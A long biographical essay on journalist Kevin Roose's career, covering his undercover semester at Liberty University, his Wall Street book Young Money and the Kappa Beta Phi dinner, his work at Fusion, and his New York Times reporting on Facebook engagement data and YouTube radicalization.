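# Kevin Roose's career, from The Unlikely Disciple to reporting on AI

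## Brown University, Liberty University and the first book, to 2009

Kevin Roose is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence and the technology industry. As of December 2026, he is a contributing writer at The Atlantic and hosts Machine Gods, a twice-weekly podcast about AI, with the journalist Casey Newton in partnership with NPR, the public radio network. Roose lists four books on his website. The newest, *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), is about the companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people can do. The first, *The Unlikely Disciple* (2009), tells how, at nineteen, he left Brown, an Ivy League university, for a semester and enrolled under cover at Liberty University, the evangelical Christian university in Lynchburg, Virginia, that the preacher Jerry Falwell founded in 1971.

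### From Oberlin to Falwell's church

Roose grew up in Oberlin, Ohio, a small college town. He described it to the magazine of the Evangelical Covenant Church (October 2009) as "a crunchy liberal enclave". His parents had worked for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in the 1970s and belonged to a Quaker church that focused mostly on peace and social justice. The family went to services now and then and never said grace. At Brown University, Roose majored in English, sang in an a cappella group and wrote an opinion column for the student newspaper, the Brown Daily Herald.

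He also found work with A. J. Jacobs, a Brown graduate and editor at Esquire who was writing *The Year of Living Biblically*, about trying to follow the Bible's rules literally. According to Piazza's *Inside America's Holiest University* (2009), Roose turned up on Jacobs's doorstep asking for a job, and Jacobs took him on as an unpaid intern in the role of a slave, since the Bible permits a man to own one. Roose was still quoting Jacobs seven years after his first book, when he returned to Brown to advise young writers. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Roose ’09.5 discusses making it as writer today* (2016), he ended with a line from Jacobs about saying yes to adventures.

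In 2006 the job took Roose to Lynchburg, where Jacobs was researching a chapter at Thomas Road Baptist Church, Falwell's megachurch. While waiting in the lobby, Roose talked to some Liberty students, one of whom asked whether he knew Christ. He politely said that it wasn't his thing, and the conversation continued awkwardly for a few minutes before ending. The encounter gave him a subject to write about and a reason to go undercover, because he now thought that evangelical students would never talk in front of a declared outsider the way they talk among themselves.

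### The semester

That autumn, early in his second year, Roose applied to Liberty as a transfer student and asked a Brown dean whether he could study there for a semester and write a book about it. The dean said he didn't think any student had ever asked him that, then corrected himself, saying, "Actually, I'm sure no one has." Roose (2009) recounts the exchange in *Crossing the God Divide*, a long essay for Brown's alumni magazine. His parents were mortified. His roommate, a gay activist, briefly stopped speaking to him.

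Roose had a publisher, Grand Central Publishing, before he reached Lynchburg, the Associated Press reported when the book came out. The book was therefore commissioned from the start, which matters for judging the deception. It is less clear what kind of book he had promised. Roose has said that he meant to build a bridge and had decided against mockery because it was too easy. Karen Swallow Prior, who chaired Liberty's English department and talked with him for an hour before publication, wrote in *Surprised by Love* (Books & Culture, 2009) that he had pitched it as "a left hook" in the fight between secularists and believers. Both accounts could be true, since writers sometimes pitch one book and write another.

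To prepare for Liberty, Roose had his one evangelical friend drill him on scripture, and he bought a Christian self-help book called *30 Days to Taming Your Tongue* to stop himself cursing. He arrived for the spring semester of 2007 under his own name. His cover story was that he came from Brown and, when people asked why he had left, that he wanted to see what a Christian college was like. In an interview that covered the ethics of the project, he told Portnoy (2009) that his rule was to do "as little lying as possible".

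The rule allowed Roose one large lie, about his faith. According to the Religion Dispatches review *Undercover at Falwell’s Liberty University, Finding Common Ground*, he told his new friends that he had recently accepted Jesus as his savior. Kirkus Reviews' review of *The Unlikely Disciple* also says he posed as a recent convert. He also kept the book secret from all the students.

Liberty's 46-page code of conduct, the Liberty Way, banned drinking, smoking, dancing, cursing, R-rated movies and hugs of more than three seconds, and set a $10 fine for kissing. Roose mostly kept the rules, but he received four reprimands for sleeping through convocation, the chapel service that students attended three times a week. He took Liberty's required courses, including Old and New Testament, a creationist biology class and an introduction to evangelism. The correct answer to one true-or-false question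 was that Noah's Ark was large enough to hold various kinds of dinosaurs; his professor suggested they may have been teenagers, and so smaller. Roose also sang in the choir at Thomas Road, met a pastor for spiritual guidance and sat in on a support group for students trying to stop masturbating. He slipped off to bathrooms to write down material for the book, and recorded some of it during lectures. By the end he had 500 pages of notes, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Roose's biblical ruse leads to book* (2009).

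Over spring break he joined a mission trip to Daytona Beach, Florida, where Liberty students approached drunken vacationers and tried to convert them, mostly without success. *The unlikely disciple* (The Immanent Frame, 2009) reprints a passage in which Roose is puzzled that the group had no plan for anyone who said yes. The students had no local church to send converts to and didn't even ask for their contact details. He later told an interviewer from the Evangelical Covenant Church that the method itself was wrong. The evangelists hid their purpose, worked their way into a conversation and then brought up God, which he called "really deceptive". The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Roose, who was hiding his own purpose from the students in his dormitory.

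### The Falwell interview

In late April Roose interviewed Falwell for an hour for the Liberty Champion, the campus newspaper. It was Falwell's last print interview; he died two weeks later, at 73. The paper's faculty adviser had assigned the piece to Roose, a newcomer she barely knew, and wrote to remind him that such interviews normally went to trusted senior staff.

With the paper's agreement, Roose asked Falwell about his hobbies and left out abortion, gay marriage and Iraq. In *Jerry Falwell the Final Interview*, an excerpt from the book, Roose writes that he hoped questions too banal for a sermon would show him an ordinary man. He learned that Falwell owned between 40 and 50 red ties, watched the TV show *24*, drank a bottle of diet peach Snapple every afternoon in about five seconds, and had once set off a stink bomb under the president of a rival Christian university. Near the end,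 Roose asked about the country's greatest cultural deficit, and Falwell said it was the breakdown of the family. When pressed on gay marriage, Falwell called it serious but "pretty well hedged in".

Roose concluded that Falwell was no fraud and believed every word he preached, and that this sincerity explained why so many kind students followed a man Roose found almost unredeemable. The evidence for this is a bit thin: an hour of small talk, a semester of sermons, and the absence of any sexual or financial scandal. The same chapter also describes a letter Falwell sent to supporters after he had blamed the September 11 attacks on feminists and gay people, among others. In it he said he was the victim of a smear campaign and asked them for $50 or $100. A sincere man could have sent that letter, but Roose doesn't really consider whether it undercuts his conclusion. He was more guarded about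 Falwell's charm, and wrote in his alumni essay that praising the grandfatherly side of such a man was like complimenting the builders of the Death Star on their metalwork.

### What Roose argues, and what changed in him

Roose argues that the divide between secular and evangelical students is real but much smaller than either side thinks, and that ignorance sustains it. He had expected zealots, but the students he met at Liberty gossiped, worried about exams, broke rules and, late at night, admitted doubts. He told the Evangelical Covenant Church's magazine that because the professors presented only one side, students supplied the other themselves in the dorm. His friends at Brown e-mailed to ask if anyone was torturing him, while his friends at Liberty imagined secular life as one long orgy. He thought more contact would help, and told Christianity Today that he would like secular and evangelical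 colleges to swap students for a semester.

The hostility to gay people at Liberty wore on Roose, and he never came to terms with it. Not all the students struck him as mild, either. After a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in April 2007, one student infuriated him by remarking that the deaths paled beside the number of abortions.

Roose's beliefs changed, though not as much as his Liberty friends had hoped. The biggest change was that he prayed more. Before Liberty he had prayed only when a plane was taking off or landing, he told Religion News Service in *10 minutes with ... Kevin Roose*, but by 2009 he was trying to pray every morning. He wasn't sure that anyone was listening, but spending half an hour thinking about other people's troubles made him kinder. He did not become an evangelical, because he was not convinced that the Bible is without error or that Jesus is the only way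 to heaven, and he thought it would be dishonest to pretend he was. He was willing to call himself a Christian but admitted that he had more moments of disbelief than of belief. The semester had also affected him in ways he didn't like. Back at Brown, he was shocked to see a gay couple holding hands, and then shocked by his own reaction.

### The deception

After the semester, Roose went back to tell his friends the truth. His essay dates the visit to a few months later, while John Rolfe Gardiner's *At Liberty to Divulge*, in The American Scholar, dates it to the following spring, when Roose already had the manuscript. Roose later called the lying "the worst thing I had ever done". He expected his friends to be furious, but by his account they all forgave him at once. When he asked his roommate how that was possible after a whole semester of lies, the roommate answered, "how can I not forgive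 you when I have been forgiven for everything?"

This is a moving story, but nearly all of it comes from Roose, who had a book to sell. Prior repeats the roommate's line, but she also got it from Roose. The Associated Press found one of the deceived students, Brian Colas, a former student body president who had befriended Roose. Colas was not much troubled, though he said he might have been if Roose had told him he was writing an exposé or if the book had been unfair. So Colas was excusing the deception because of how the book turned out, which nobody at Liberty could have known in the spring of 2007. Roose seems to have felt that forgiveness had limits, because he broke off a budding romance with a Liberty student rather than continue it under false pretenses or tell her who he was.

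Roose defends the deception in WRVO's *Undercover At An Evangelical University*, saying it gave him a more accurate and "actually a fairer picture" of the people he deceived. The failed conversation in the church lobby is some evidence for that. But the cover also limited the accuracy of his picture, as Sarah More McCann pointed out in her otherwise glowing review, The Christian Science Monitor's *The Unlikely Disciple*. To stay hidden, Roose had to let his friends' remarks about race, gender and sexuality pass, so he rarely found out how they would have defended them. He told Portnoy much the same. At most, he mentioned that some people read the Bible as allowing same-sex relationships, and his hallmates mostly rolled their eyes.

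A weekend Roose describes in the alumni essay poses a worse problem for the thesis. A gay, Jewish friend from Brown came to visit and got along with everyone, and Roose takes this as a sign that the two schools are closer than he had thought. But the friend had told nobody that he was gay or Jewish, and Roose concedes that things would have gone less smoothly if he had. Cecilia Kiely, a Brown graduate, objected in a letter the magazine printed under the heading *The God Divide: Good or Bad?* (2009) that people can all get along "just as long as we hide who we are". It's hard to answer her with evidence from the semester itself. The better evidence for Roose is that his friends kept calling him after the confession, when they knew that he was a liberal and, in their terms, unsaved, though this shows only how they treated a straight man they already liked.

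### How Liberty and the reviewers took it

Jerry Falwell Jr., who had succeeded his father as Liberty's chancellor, told Piazza in the week of publication that Roose had been fair and had done "an excellent job", though he had not read the book and was relying on his wife's account. He complained that Roose gave too much space to rule-breakers, when over 90 percent of students tried to keep the code. He was more critical in a statement to the Associated Press, saying that Roose had held a "distorted view" of Liberty before he arrived and had given an incomplete picture of it. Roose concedes the first point on nearly every page. The second has some merit, and Prior, who had read the book, argued it better. She noted that Roose took only freshman-level religion and general education courses, none of them in his own major, and then judged the university's academic rigor. She called the result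 "a spoonful of batter" rather than the slice he had meant to serve. She also thought he blamed conservative theology for much that was simply Southern.

Even so, Prior admired the book and its author, as did Ray Nothstine, a conservative evangelical who reviewed it for Religion & Liberty Online. Nothstine credited Roose with demolishing the left's stereotypes of places like Liberty and objected mainly to his kind words for a more liberal wing of evangelicalism.

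The harsher judgments came from outside the evangelical world. Kirkus's reviewer thought Roose had grown too close to the students, lost much of his objectivity and dwelt on the pleasant side of his own transformation, and called the book "problematic but engaging". Roose partly agreed, telling Religion News Service that he wished he had known beforehand that he would not stay a neutral observer. Some Brown alumni were angrier. One accused him of appeasing a homophobic ideology, and another dismissed him as just a kid who might have some interesting ideas by thirty-five or forty.

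The criticism about closeness seems right, but it is less serious than Kirkus suggests, because Roose reports his own drift as it happens and readers can allow for it.

*Correction: the sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The criticism about closeness is fair, but it cuts less deep than Kirkus suggests, because Roose reports his own drift as it happens and a reader can allow for it."*

Roose was still an undergraduate through all of this. The semester away had put him behind his class, and in March 2009 the alumni magazine reported that he planned to graduate the following winter. The Brown Daily Herald listed his class as '09.5, which indicates a mid-year graduation, that month and again in 2016, and the Evangelical Covenant Church's magazine still described him as a senior in October 2009. He therefore most likely graduated in the winter of 2009–10. When the Herald asked what he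 would do next, he said he might write another book or freelance, and that he would pray about it. He next covered Wall Street for The New York Times.

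## Wall Street reporting, Young Money, New York magazine and Fusion, 2010 to 2017

In 2010 Roose was out of college, new to New York and jobless in a recession when Floyd Norris, a financial columnist at The New York Times, e-mailed him to say he had liked *The Unlikely Disciple*. Roose, who was considering journalism school, asked him to lunch and questioned him for an hour in the Times cafeteria. Norris thought journalism school was probably overrated and told him to get a job in a newsroom, preferably covering business, and learn from the best reporters there. *Leaving The Times*, the farewell Roose posted in 2026, also quotes Norris as saying that a reporter earns the respect of the people he covers "not by being a cheerleader but by being accurate".

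The next year Roose got a job at the Times, covering investment banks for DealBook, the paper's financial news service. By his own account he was "horribly underqualified". He once mixed up profit and revenue in a story on a bank's quarterly earnings, and an executive called his editor, screaming. He used to tell friends that instead of going to journalism school, he sat beside Andrew Ross Sorkin, Susanne Craig and Jim Stewart, where he could hear how they handled their sources. He wrote about bank layoffs and about Lloyd Blankfein, who ran Goldman Sachs, and he spent a day living as a billionaire for a story on wealth (Roush, 2012). *New York magazine hires NYT biz reporter* (Roush, 2012) reported on May 9, 2012 that Roose was leaving the Times after about a year.

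### Eight junior bankers

He was already well into a second book, *Young Money*. Christianity Today (2014) places the reporting for it between 2010 and 2013, so Roose began it before the DealBook job and finished it afterwards. For about a year, he covered the banks for the Times while interviewing a few of the industry's most junior employees about their lives for the book.

Roose ruled out going undercover again because he expected a Google search to turn up his time at Liberty and ruin his cover, Drew Toal writes in *A Cautionary Tale For Aspiring 1-Percenters In 'Young Money'* (2014), an NPR review carried by WRVO. Instead, he persuaded eight recent graduates, most of them analysts on two-year contracts at big banks, to let him follow them through their first years at work. He also took an Excel boot camp and had dinner with Harvard undergraduates who ran their own hedge fund and thought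 Goldman Sachs was too charitable.

In *Exclusive First Read*, an extract that NPR published before the book came out, Roose (2014) introduces one of the eight analysts, "Arjun Khan", as he brushes lint off a $179 suit before his first day at Citigroup. According to a note above the extract, Roose changed the analysts' names and personal details and the names of some of the firms. This protected people who could have lost their jobs, but it also means readers can't check much, including whether the bank in a given scene is the real one. By the chapter's dates, Arjun started in the summer of 2009, when Roose was still at Brown, so unless Roose changed the date too, the descriptions of Arjun's tense neck and turning stomach come from Arjun's memory.

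First-year analysts earned about $70,000, plus a bonus that could pass $50,000, and worked more than 100 hours a week. One said that a "banker nine-to-five" started in the morning and ended shortly before the following dawn, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek review quoted in The American Conservative's *The Elite Menace*. Another, on a six-figure income, calculated that he made about $16 an hour. On $100,000, that would take 120 hours a week with no holidays, so he was probably counting his pay after tax.

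The worst part of an analyst's job was having no control over the hours. "At-will scheduling is the bane of the young analyst's existence", Roose writes in a passage quoted in Reading the Markets' *Roose, Young Money* (2014). A message on a Saturday could send an analyst back to the office, and relationships broke down over cancelled dinners. Publishers Weekly's *Young Money*, a short and admiring review, mentions abusive bosses and suicidal thoughts. Arjun, one of the analysts, developed a rare autoimmune disease. Toal treats it as a consequence of the job, but the Businessweek reviewer wrote only that Arjun suspected his hours were a factor, and the evidence doesn't really support a stronger claim.

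The work disappointed them too. "Jeremy", who sold commodities at Goldman, told his new boss that he liked the idea of helping companies hedge their fuel costs. The boss told him they weren't there to save the world. "Soo-jin", a risk analyst at Deutsche Bank, was the only woman in her division who was not an administrative assistant. Roose's sources came to see high finance as "completely amoral" and thought a deal might do some good for society, but only by coincidence.

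### Why graduates went to the banks, and why some left

To find out why students took jobs on Wall Street, Roose went to the University of Pennsylvania and watched hundreds of them arrive for a Morgan Stanley recruiting session. About 30 percent of Penn's graduating class had gone into finance in 2009, the year after the crash. At Wharton, Penn's business school, more than half of undergraduates usually did.

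A second-year Goldman analyst told Roose that money was only part of the attraction. "But mostly, they do it because it's easy", he said. The banks came to campus, asked for little more than a résumé dropped in a box, and promised an answer in the fall of senior year, months before most other employers. Since the early 1980s they had also hired graduates for two-year terms, known as "two and out", which let them recruit students who didn't want to be bankers but wanted to put off choosing a career. Some never left, and Roose calls them "accidental financiers", people with philosophy or history degrees who were still working at banks three decades later.

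This explains some recruits well, but it's hard to reconcile with others in the same two chapters. Morgan Stanley had accepted 1.3 percent of its applicants in one recent year. Arjun went to Fordham, which was outside the small group of colleges where banks usually recruited. He had spent thousands of hours preparing and wanted nothing except investment banking. Banking was the easy choice mainly for students the banks were already pursuing, and even at Penn, Roose found most of the enthusiasm genuine.

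Roose left Penn wondering whether finance's allure was irresistible. The careers of his eight subjects suggest that it wasn't. Only three were still in finance when the book came out, and three others had left for technology startups, according to KUNC's *What It Was Like To Be A Wall Street Recruit After The Bailouts* (2014), an NPR report. "The sex appeal is in Silicon Valley now", Roose told NPR. He cited a survey of where young people wanted to work, in which Google, Apple and Facebook ranked at the top and JPMorgan, the highest-ranked bank, was 41st.

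The book already describes graduates turning from banks to technology firms. In her American Banker review, *'Young Money' Explains Why Banks Are Out of Touch on Talent*, Maria Aspan reports Roose's argument that banks with shrinking bonuses and less job security would no longer get their pick of graduates. Roose was glad of the change and thought Wall Street had held a "monopoly on brilliance" for too long. But three people out of eight are not much evidence of a trend, and the survey measured what young people wanted, not where they ended up.

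### The Kappa Beta Phi dinner

The best-known chapter is about Kappa Beta Phi rather than junior bankers. This secret society of Wall Street executives dates from 1929 and inducts new members at an annual black-tie dinner. Roose, still a Times reporter, put on a rented tuxedo, slipped past the sign-in desk at the St. Regis Hotel in Manhattan and took a seat. He thinks the other guests took him for a waiter. *Kappa Beta Phi, Wall Street's Secretive Fraternity, Exposed By Kevin Roose*, in International Business Times, dates the dinner to January 19, 2012.

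About two hundred people were there, including executives from nearly every bank the government had considered too big to fail. *1% Jokes and Plutocrats In Drag* (Roose, 2014) describes the investor Wilbur Ross, that year's leader or "Grand Swipe", presiding in purple velvet moccasins embroidered with the society's Greek letters. Ross welcomed 21 "neophytes", who had to perform in wigs and gold-sequined skirts while members threw petits fours and wine-soaked napkins at them. Paul Queally, a private equity executive, told a joke comparing Hillary Clinton to a catfish and another about Barney Frank, the gay congressman who had co-written the new banking law. Warren Stephens, the head of an investment bank, put on a Confederate flag hat and sang a version of "Dixie" about getting loans from the Federal Reserve. One of the last numbers was "Bailout King", sung to the tune of ABBA's "Dancing Queen".

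Roose gave himself away by filming on his phone. Michael Novogratz, a billionaire hedge fund manager at his table, asked who he was, and Roose told him. Novogratz grabbed his jacket, demanded the phone and threatened to break it, but Roose held on to it. Ross and another member, Alexandra Lebenthal, then took him out to the lobby and tried to convince him that it had all been harmless. Ross offered to "pick up the phone anytime" if Roose went easy on them. Ryan Chittum remarked in CJR's *Audit Notes* (2014) that such access was especially valuable to a DealBook reporter. Roose writes that he "wasn't going to be bribed off my story".

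The story still took two years to appear. New York magazine ran it as an excerpt on February 17, 2014, the day before the book came out. Fortune's *Wall Street's secret society is more secretive than ever* (2014) had described the drag and the flying dinner rolls a month earlier, so the outline of the dinner was already public. Roose added names, jokes and recordings. The deception is much easier to defend than the one at Liberty. It lasted one evening, he named his employer when someone asked, and the people he fooled were powerful executives, several of them from firms that had needed public money to survive.

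Walking through midtown afterwards, Roose concluded that the people at the top of the industry had lost touch with reality. He also concluded that they were afraid, because they would speak their minds only in front of people they had chosen. And he thought many of them had surely been first-year bankers once, before the pursuit of money and power changed them. Boing Boing's *Report from a meeting of Wall Street's secret, tasteless plutocrats' club* (2014) reprints these conclusions.

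The last of these is hard to reconcile with what he said in The Real News Network's *Kevin Roose talks about sneaking into a secret wall street society initiation*. There he described the book's thesis as a generation gap between the diners, an "old, obsolete generation", and the more conscientious recruits coming up behind them. As evidence he offered his eight analysts, who were as offended by the dinner as he was. But if the diners had been decent at twenty-two as well, the analysts' disgust is very weak evidence of how they will behave at fifty-five. Roberts (2014), in *Bright lights, big money, lost souls*, a review for Fortune, had the "sinking feeling" that many of the recruits were the society's future members. Most of the eight had also already left finance, so they would not be running banks. Roose himself expected no reform from within, and told the interviewer that change would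 have to come from outside.

### How reviewers took the book

*Young Money* became a New York Times bestseller, and the television host Chris Hayes reviewed it for the Times in April 2014. Aspan, writing for bankers, called it "engaging, entertaining and ultimately damning". Kirkus Reviews (2014) recommended it to young people considering investment banking, but said the fear and uncertainty Roose found on Wall Street were much like those in the rest of the economy.

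Roberts found *Young Money* fun and fast but wasn't sure who it was for, because anyone who worked in business in Manhattan already knew that young bankers were miserable. He also wanted more analysis. For example, when "Chelsea", a Bank of America recruit, fights back tears over being assigned to a department she barely understands, Roose doesn't ask whether all recruits start out this lost. Toal missed the immediacy of *The Unlikely Disciple* and thought *Young Money* suffered because Roose had not been a young banker himself.

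Both reviewers admired the dinner scene but thought it didn't fit the rest of the book. They have a point, since it is the only long scene with Roose at the center of the action, and it makes the secondhand stories seem less vivid. The complaint about analysis is less fair to the recruiting chapter, which has plenty of it.

### From finance to technology

Roose had been at New York magazine for almost two years when *Young Money* came out. The magazine had hired him in May 2012 as its website's lead business writer, to report from both New York and Silicon Valley. The site's editorial director, Ben Williams, called them "the two great money centers" and wanted stories on companies "from Instagram to Goldman Sachs". Technology was therefore part of the job from the start, well before Roose wrote that ambitious graduates were also moving toward it.

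Between May 2012 and October 2014, Roose's focus gradually shifted from Wall Street to technology, though no single article or appointment marks the change. Around the publication of *Young Money* in February 2014, his biographical note called him a "business and technology writer". That autumn, his next employer praised his coverage of the technology industry and the culture it had created in the Bay Area, and didn't mention banks.

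Roose next joined Fusion, a joint venture of Disney and the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision. Re/code, a technology news site, reported the move on October 31, 2014 (Roush, 2014, *Fusion hires New York magazine biz/tech writer Roose*). Roose told Re/code that Fusion was "the most ambitious experiment happening in media right now". He would work under Alexis Madrigal, who ran its Silicon Valley bureau and wanted a kind of research lab for technology journalism. In a staff memo published by Talking Biz News, Fusion's chief executive, Isaac Lee, said Roose would write for the website, help manage the bureau's editorial team and co-produce a television show. Lee also announced the hiring of Kashmir Hill, a privacy reporter from Forbes, and Daniela Hernandez, a neurobiologist by training who had written about artificial intelligence for Wired.

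Short biographies give Roose different titles at Fusion, mostly because he held several. He joined as a senior editor and television producer. In March 2016 The Brown Daily Herald called him a news director, and by the time he left he was a vice president in charge of editorial projects and strategy. On his current website, he omits Fusion and says only that he wrote for New York magazine before the Times.

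### Real Future

Roose co-hosted *Real Future*, a documentary television series on technology and society. For its eighth episode, from February 24, 2016, he invited expert hackers to attack him. Companies pay for such tests of their own systems, and Roose said in WNYC's *Why You Should Put a Post-It Over Your Laptop Camera* (2016) that he wanted "the personal version". His terms, reproduced in De Maesschalck's *This guy dared hackers to hack him (video)* (2016), barred the hackers from stealing money, revealing private information or doing irreversible damage, and required them to help him repair his life afterwards.

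One attacker got into Roose's mobile account without using code. She phoned his carrier pretending to be his wife and played a recording of a crying baby, and the sympathetic agent gave her access. The other, Dan Tentler, sent Roose a fake security alert. When Roose followed its instructions, Tentler gained control of his laptop and stored passwords. The laptop's camera then photographed Roose every two minutes. Roose (2016), in *I dared two expert hackers to destroy my life. Here’s what happened*, begins with the laptop saying in a robotic voice that he looked bored. He went to DefCon, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, to see the results. Tentler told him there, "I could have made you homeless and penniless", according to BGR's *'I Could Have Made You Homeless'*.

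The episode is more useful for showing how the attacks worked than for judging how likely an ordinary person is to face them, since few people have two experts targeting them for weeks. Both attacks depended on fooling a person, and one of the two people fooled was a technology reporter who knew that somebody was trying.

Fusion was less stable. MediaPost's *Fusion Ups Stewart To EIC* reported that in October 2016 it appointed its third editor in chief in under three years. Madrigal, the second, moved to another position. The new editor also had to help absorb the former Gawker Media sites, which Univision had just bought out of bankruptcy for $135 million. Roose left less than a year later. In his 2026 farewell to the Times, he mentioned an "Ill-Fated New Media Venture" that he would not name "out of respect for the dead", and the dates fit only Fusion. *Roose joining New York Times as biz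 columnist* (Roush, 2017) reported that on Friday, June 9, 2017, the Times's business editor told her staff that Roose would return on Monday.

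## The New York Times column on platforms, podcasts and automation, 2017 to 2022

The New York Times announced Roose's move to its business section in June 2017 under the headline "Kevin Roose Joins Biz Day". His column there, The Shift, "examines the intersection of technology, business and culture", according to a Times event biography. That scope included nearly every subject he had covered at New York magazine and Fusion.

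About a week after Roose arrived at The New York Times, Travis Kalanick resigned under pressure as chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber. Roose shared the 2018 Gerald Loeb Award for breaking news, a major prize in business journalism, with Mike Isaac, Farhad Manjoo and Ashwin Seshagiri for "Ouster at Uber", their coverage of the resignation (Roush, 2018, *New York Times wins three Loeb Awards, Reuters wins two*).

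Roose's column covered the use of artificial intelligence for deception as early as 2018, in an article on deepfakes. These are videos in which AI software replaces one person's face with another's. On his website, he calls the article "one of the first major investigations into deepfakes, years before they became a crisis".

### Facebook's top ten

Around 2018 Roose also guest-hosted an episode of The Daily, the Times's news podcast, about a right-wing Facebook news outlet he had been covering. In his farewell to the paper, he recalled that the episode brought him more praise than any print story he had written. He came to think that listeners had more patience for complicated stories than readers, who mostly skimmed.

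Roose's best-known work about Facebook was a daily list of the ten links that got the most engagement there. By 2020 he was regularly posting it on Twitter, using data from CrowdTangle, an analytics tool that Facebook owned. Right-leaning posts, many of them dubious, often did better than those from established news organizations. Roose said he was only trying to show journalists and other heavy Twitter users what people were reading on a platform ten times as large.

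Facebook objected that CrowdTangle did not give an accurate picture of what was popular on the site. In *04 Kevin Roose, The New York Times*, a 2020 podcast interview from the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, Roose told the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, "I'm wrong according to their secret data that they won't share." Facebook had a point, because engagement is different from reach. A post that provokes fifty thousand people into commenting can outrank one that a million people see and scroll past. But while Facebook kept its viewing figures private, nobody outside the company could check how much the two rankings differed.

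Roose's proposed remedy came from his years covering banks. After the financial crisis, regulators had set stricter rules for banks whose failure could bring down others. He wanted similar rules for the largest technology companies, which would have to publish their recommendation algorithms and the measures those algorithms maximize. Zuckerman worried that people would game a published algorithm and preferred to have outside auditors inspect it in confidence.

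### Caleb Cain's viewing history

Roose's most disputed article from these years, *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), is about Caleb Cain, a 26-year-old college dropout from West Virginia who had posted a video about falling down "the alt-right rabbit hole". The alt-right was a loose movement that presented white nationalism through internet sarcasm. Roose visited Cain, talked with him for hours and got his YouTube history, which went back to 2015 and listed more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches.

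Cain said it began in late 2014, when he was broke and depressed and YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk show host who also taught that feminism was a form of socialism. He moved on to other right-wing creators. In 2016, while packing boxes at a furniture warehouse, he watched nearly 4,000 videos, more than double the previous year's total. After Donald Trump's election he explored openly white nationalist channels, though he said he never accepted their most extreme views, such as Holocaust denial. In 2018 left-wing videos began appearing in his recommendations, including some by Natalie Wynn, a former academic philosopher who rebutted the right in its own joking style. Cain dismissed them at first but kept watching, and eventually started a left-wing channel himself.

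Roose connected this story to changes in YouTube's software. In 2012 its engineers stopped tuning recommendations mainly for clicks and gave more weight to the time people spent watching. In 2015 Google Brain, an AI research team at YouTube's parent company, began rebuilding the system around neural networks. It later added Reinforce, which used reinforcement learning, a method of training software by trial and reward, to expand users' tastes and keep them watching over the long term. Roose learned of Reinforce from a dense conference talk, the recording of which had fewer than a thousand views. He called this the "biggest breakthrough" in his reporting, according to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019), and he got experts to translate the jargon. YouTube confirmed that it used reinforcement learning but denied that its recommendations led people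 to more extreme videos. Its officials said internal tests had found the opposite, but declined to share them.

Cain's viewing history is good evidence of what he watched and when. But it doesn't list what YouTube recommended to him, so it can't show how many of those 12,000 videos he would have found anyway. It also begins after the 2014 Molyneux recommendation, so the most important step in the story depends on Cain's memory.

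The timing also casts doubt on Reinforce's role in Cain's transformation. In February 2019 Minmin Chen, a Google Brain researcher, called it YouTube's most successful launch in two years, which suggests it arrived in 2017 or later. By Roose's account, Cain's transformation was complete on election night in November 2016. Reinforce may have had more to do with Cain's turn to the left.

Roose wrote in the article that YouTube "may have played a role" in steering Cain, and that many causes of radicalization had nothing to do with social media. He is less careful on his current website, where he describes Cain as "a young man radicalized by YouTube recommendations".

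### The first dispute, and Rabbit Hole

In December 2019 Mark Ledwich, an Australian software engineer, and Anna Zaitsev, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, published a study concluding that YouTube's algorithm steered people toward mainstream sources and away from extremes. They had collected recommendations without logging in, so YouTube had no viewing history to work from. Tubefilter (2019) pointed out that the algorithm could hardly lead an anonymous visitor step by step to more radical videos. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought this flaw made the study pointless. Roose replied that researchers and journalists had no access to data on individual users' paths through YouTube, according to Quartz's *It’s hard to know if YouTube’s algorithm promotes radicalization*.

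Ledwich accused Roose and the Times of spreading a "myth". In an interview described in CJR's *The YouTube ‘radicalization engine’ debate continues* (2020), he responded that much of the research on the other side also lacked personalized data. This was true of the best-known example, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), in which Virgilio Almeida's team in Brazil examined more than 72 million comments and found users moving from milder channels to more extreme ones. The comments show that other people took paths like Cain's, but not whether recommendations led them to do so. Roose and Ledwich later debated the issue for an hour on Big Technology Podcast's *Does YouTube Radicalize?* (2021).

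By then Roose had retold Cain's story in *Rabbit Hole*, an eight-episode New York Times podcast released in spring 2020. The first three episodes were about Cain, and the last two were about believers in QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory. The show briefly topped the podcast charts and was a finalist for a Peabody, an American broadcasting award. Podcast Review's *On Rabbit Hole, Culture Wars and Algorithms Collide* called the fifth episode, on the YouTube star PewDiePie, the best, but found little intimacy in the interviews. It said the show came closest to intimacy when the team found songs from *Frozen* in Cain's history and felt like intruders.

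Roose also interviewed Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive, for the series. In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Munger objected that critics who describe technology companies' products as all-powerful are repeating a story that suits the companies. This is a fair criticism of the show's emphasis. Munger thought activists who disliked what was popular on YouTube should try to win the audience over, which is more or less what Wynn did with Cain.

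### What later studies found

The study that comes closest to Cain's case does not cover the first year or so of his move to the right. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analyzed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. The group that mainly watched far-right channels was small and did not grow, but the time people spent on those channels rose from 0.17 to 0.30 percent of all viewing. About 36 percent of far-right views came straight after another YouTube video and 41 percent after a page outside YouTube. If recommendations were pulling people toward extremes, far-right videos should have become more common late in a long session, but they didn't. People in the far-right group were three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites. The researchers cite Roose's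 article as an example of anecdotes that, "however vivid", don't show a systematic problem.

This is strong evidence against a general drift to the far right, but weaker evidence about people like Cain. Hosseinmardi and colleagues couldn't see what YouTube recommended, and they left out phones, while Cain fell asleep with videos playing on his. They also counted the YouTube homepage separately from recommendations, even though the algorithm fills that page as well. Including it raises the share of far-right views that might come from recommendations to about 44 percent. A change that took two years might not show up within a single session, though the researchers also found that most viewers stuck to one kind of channel from month to month.

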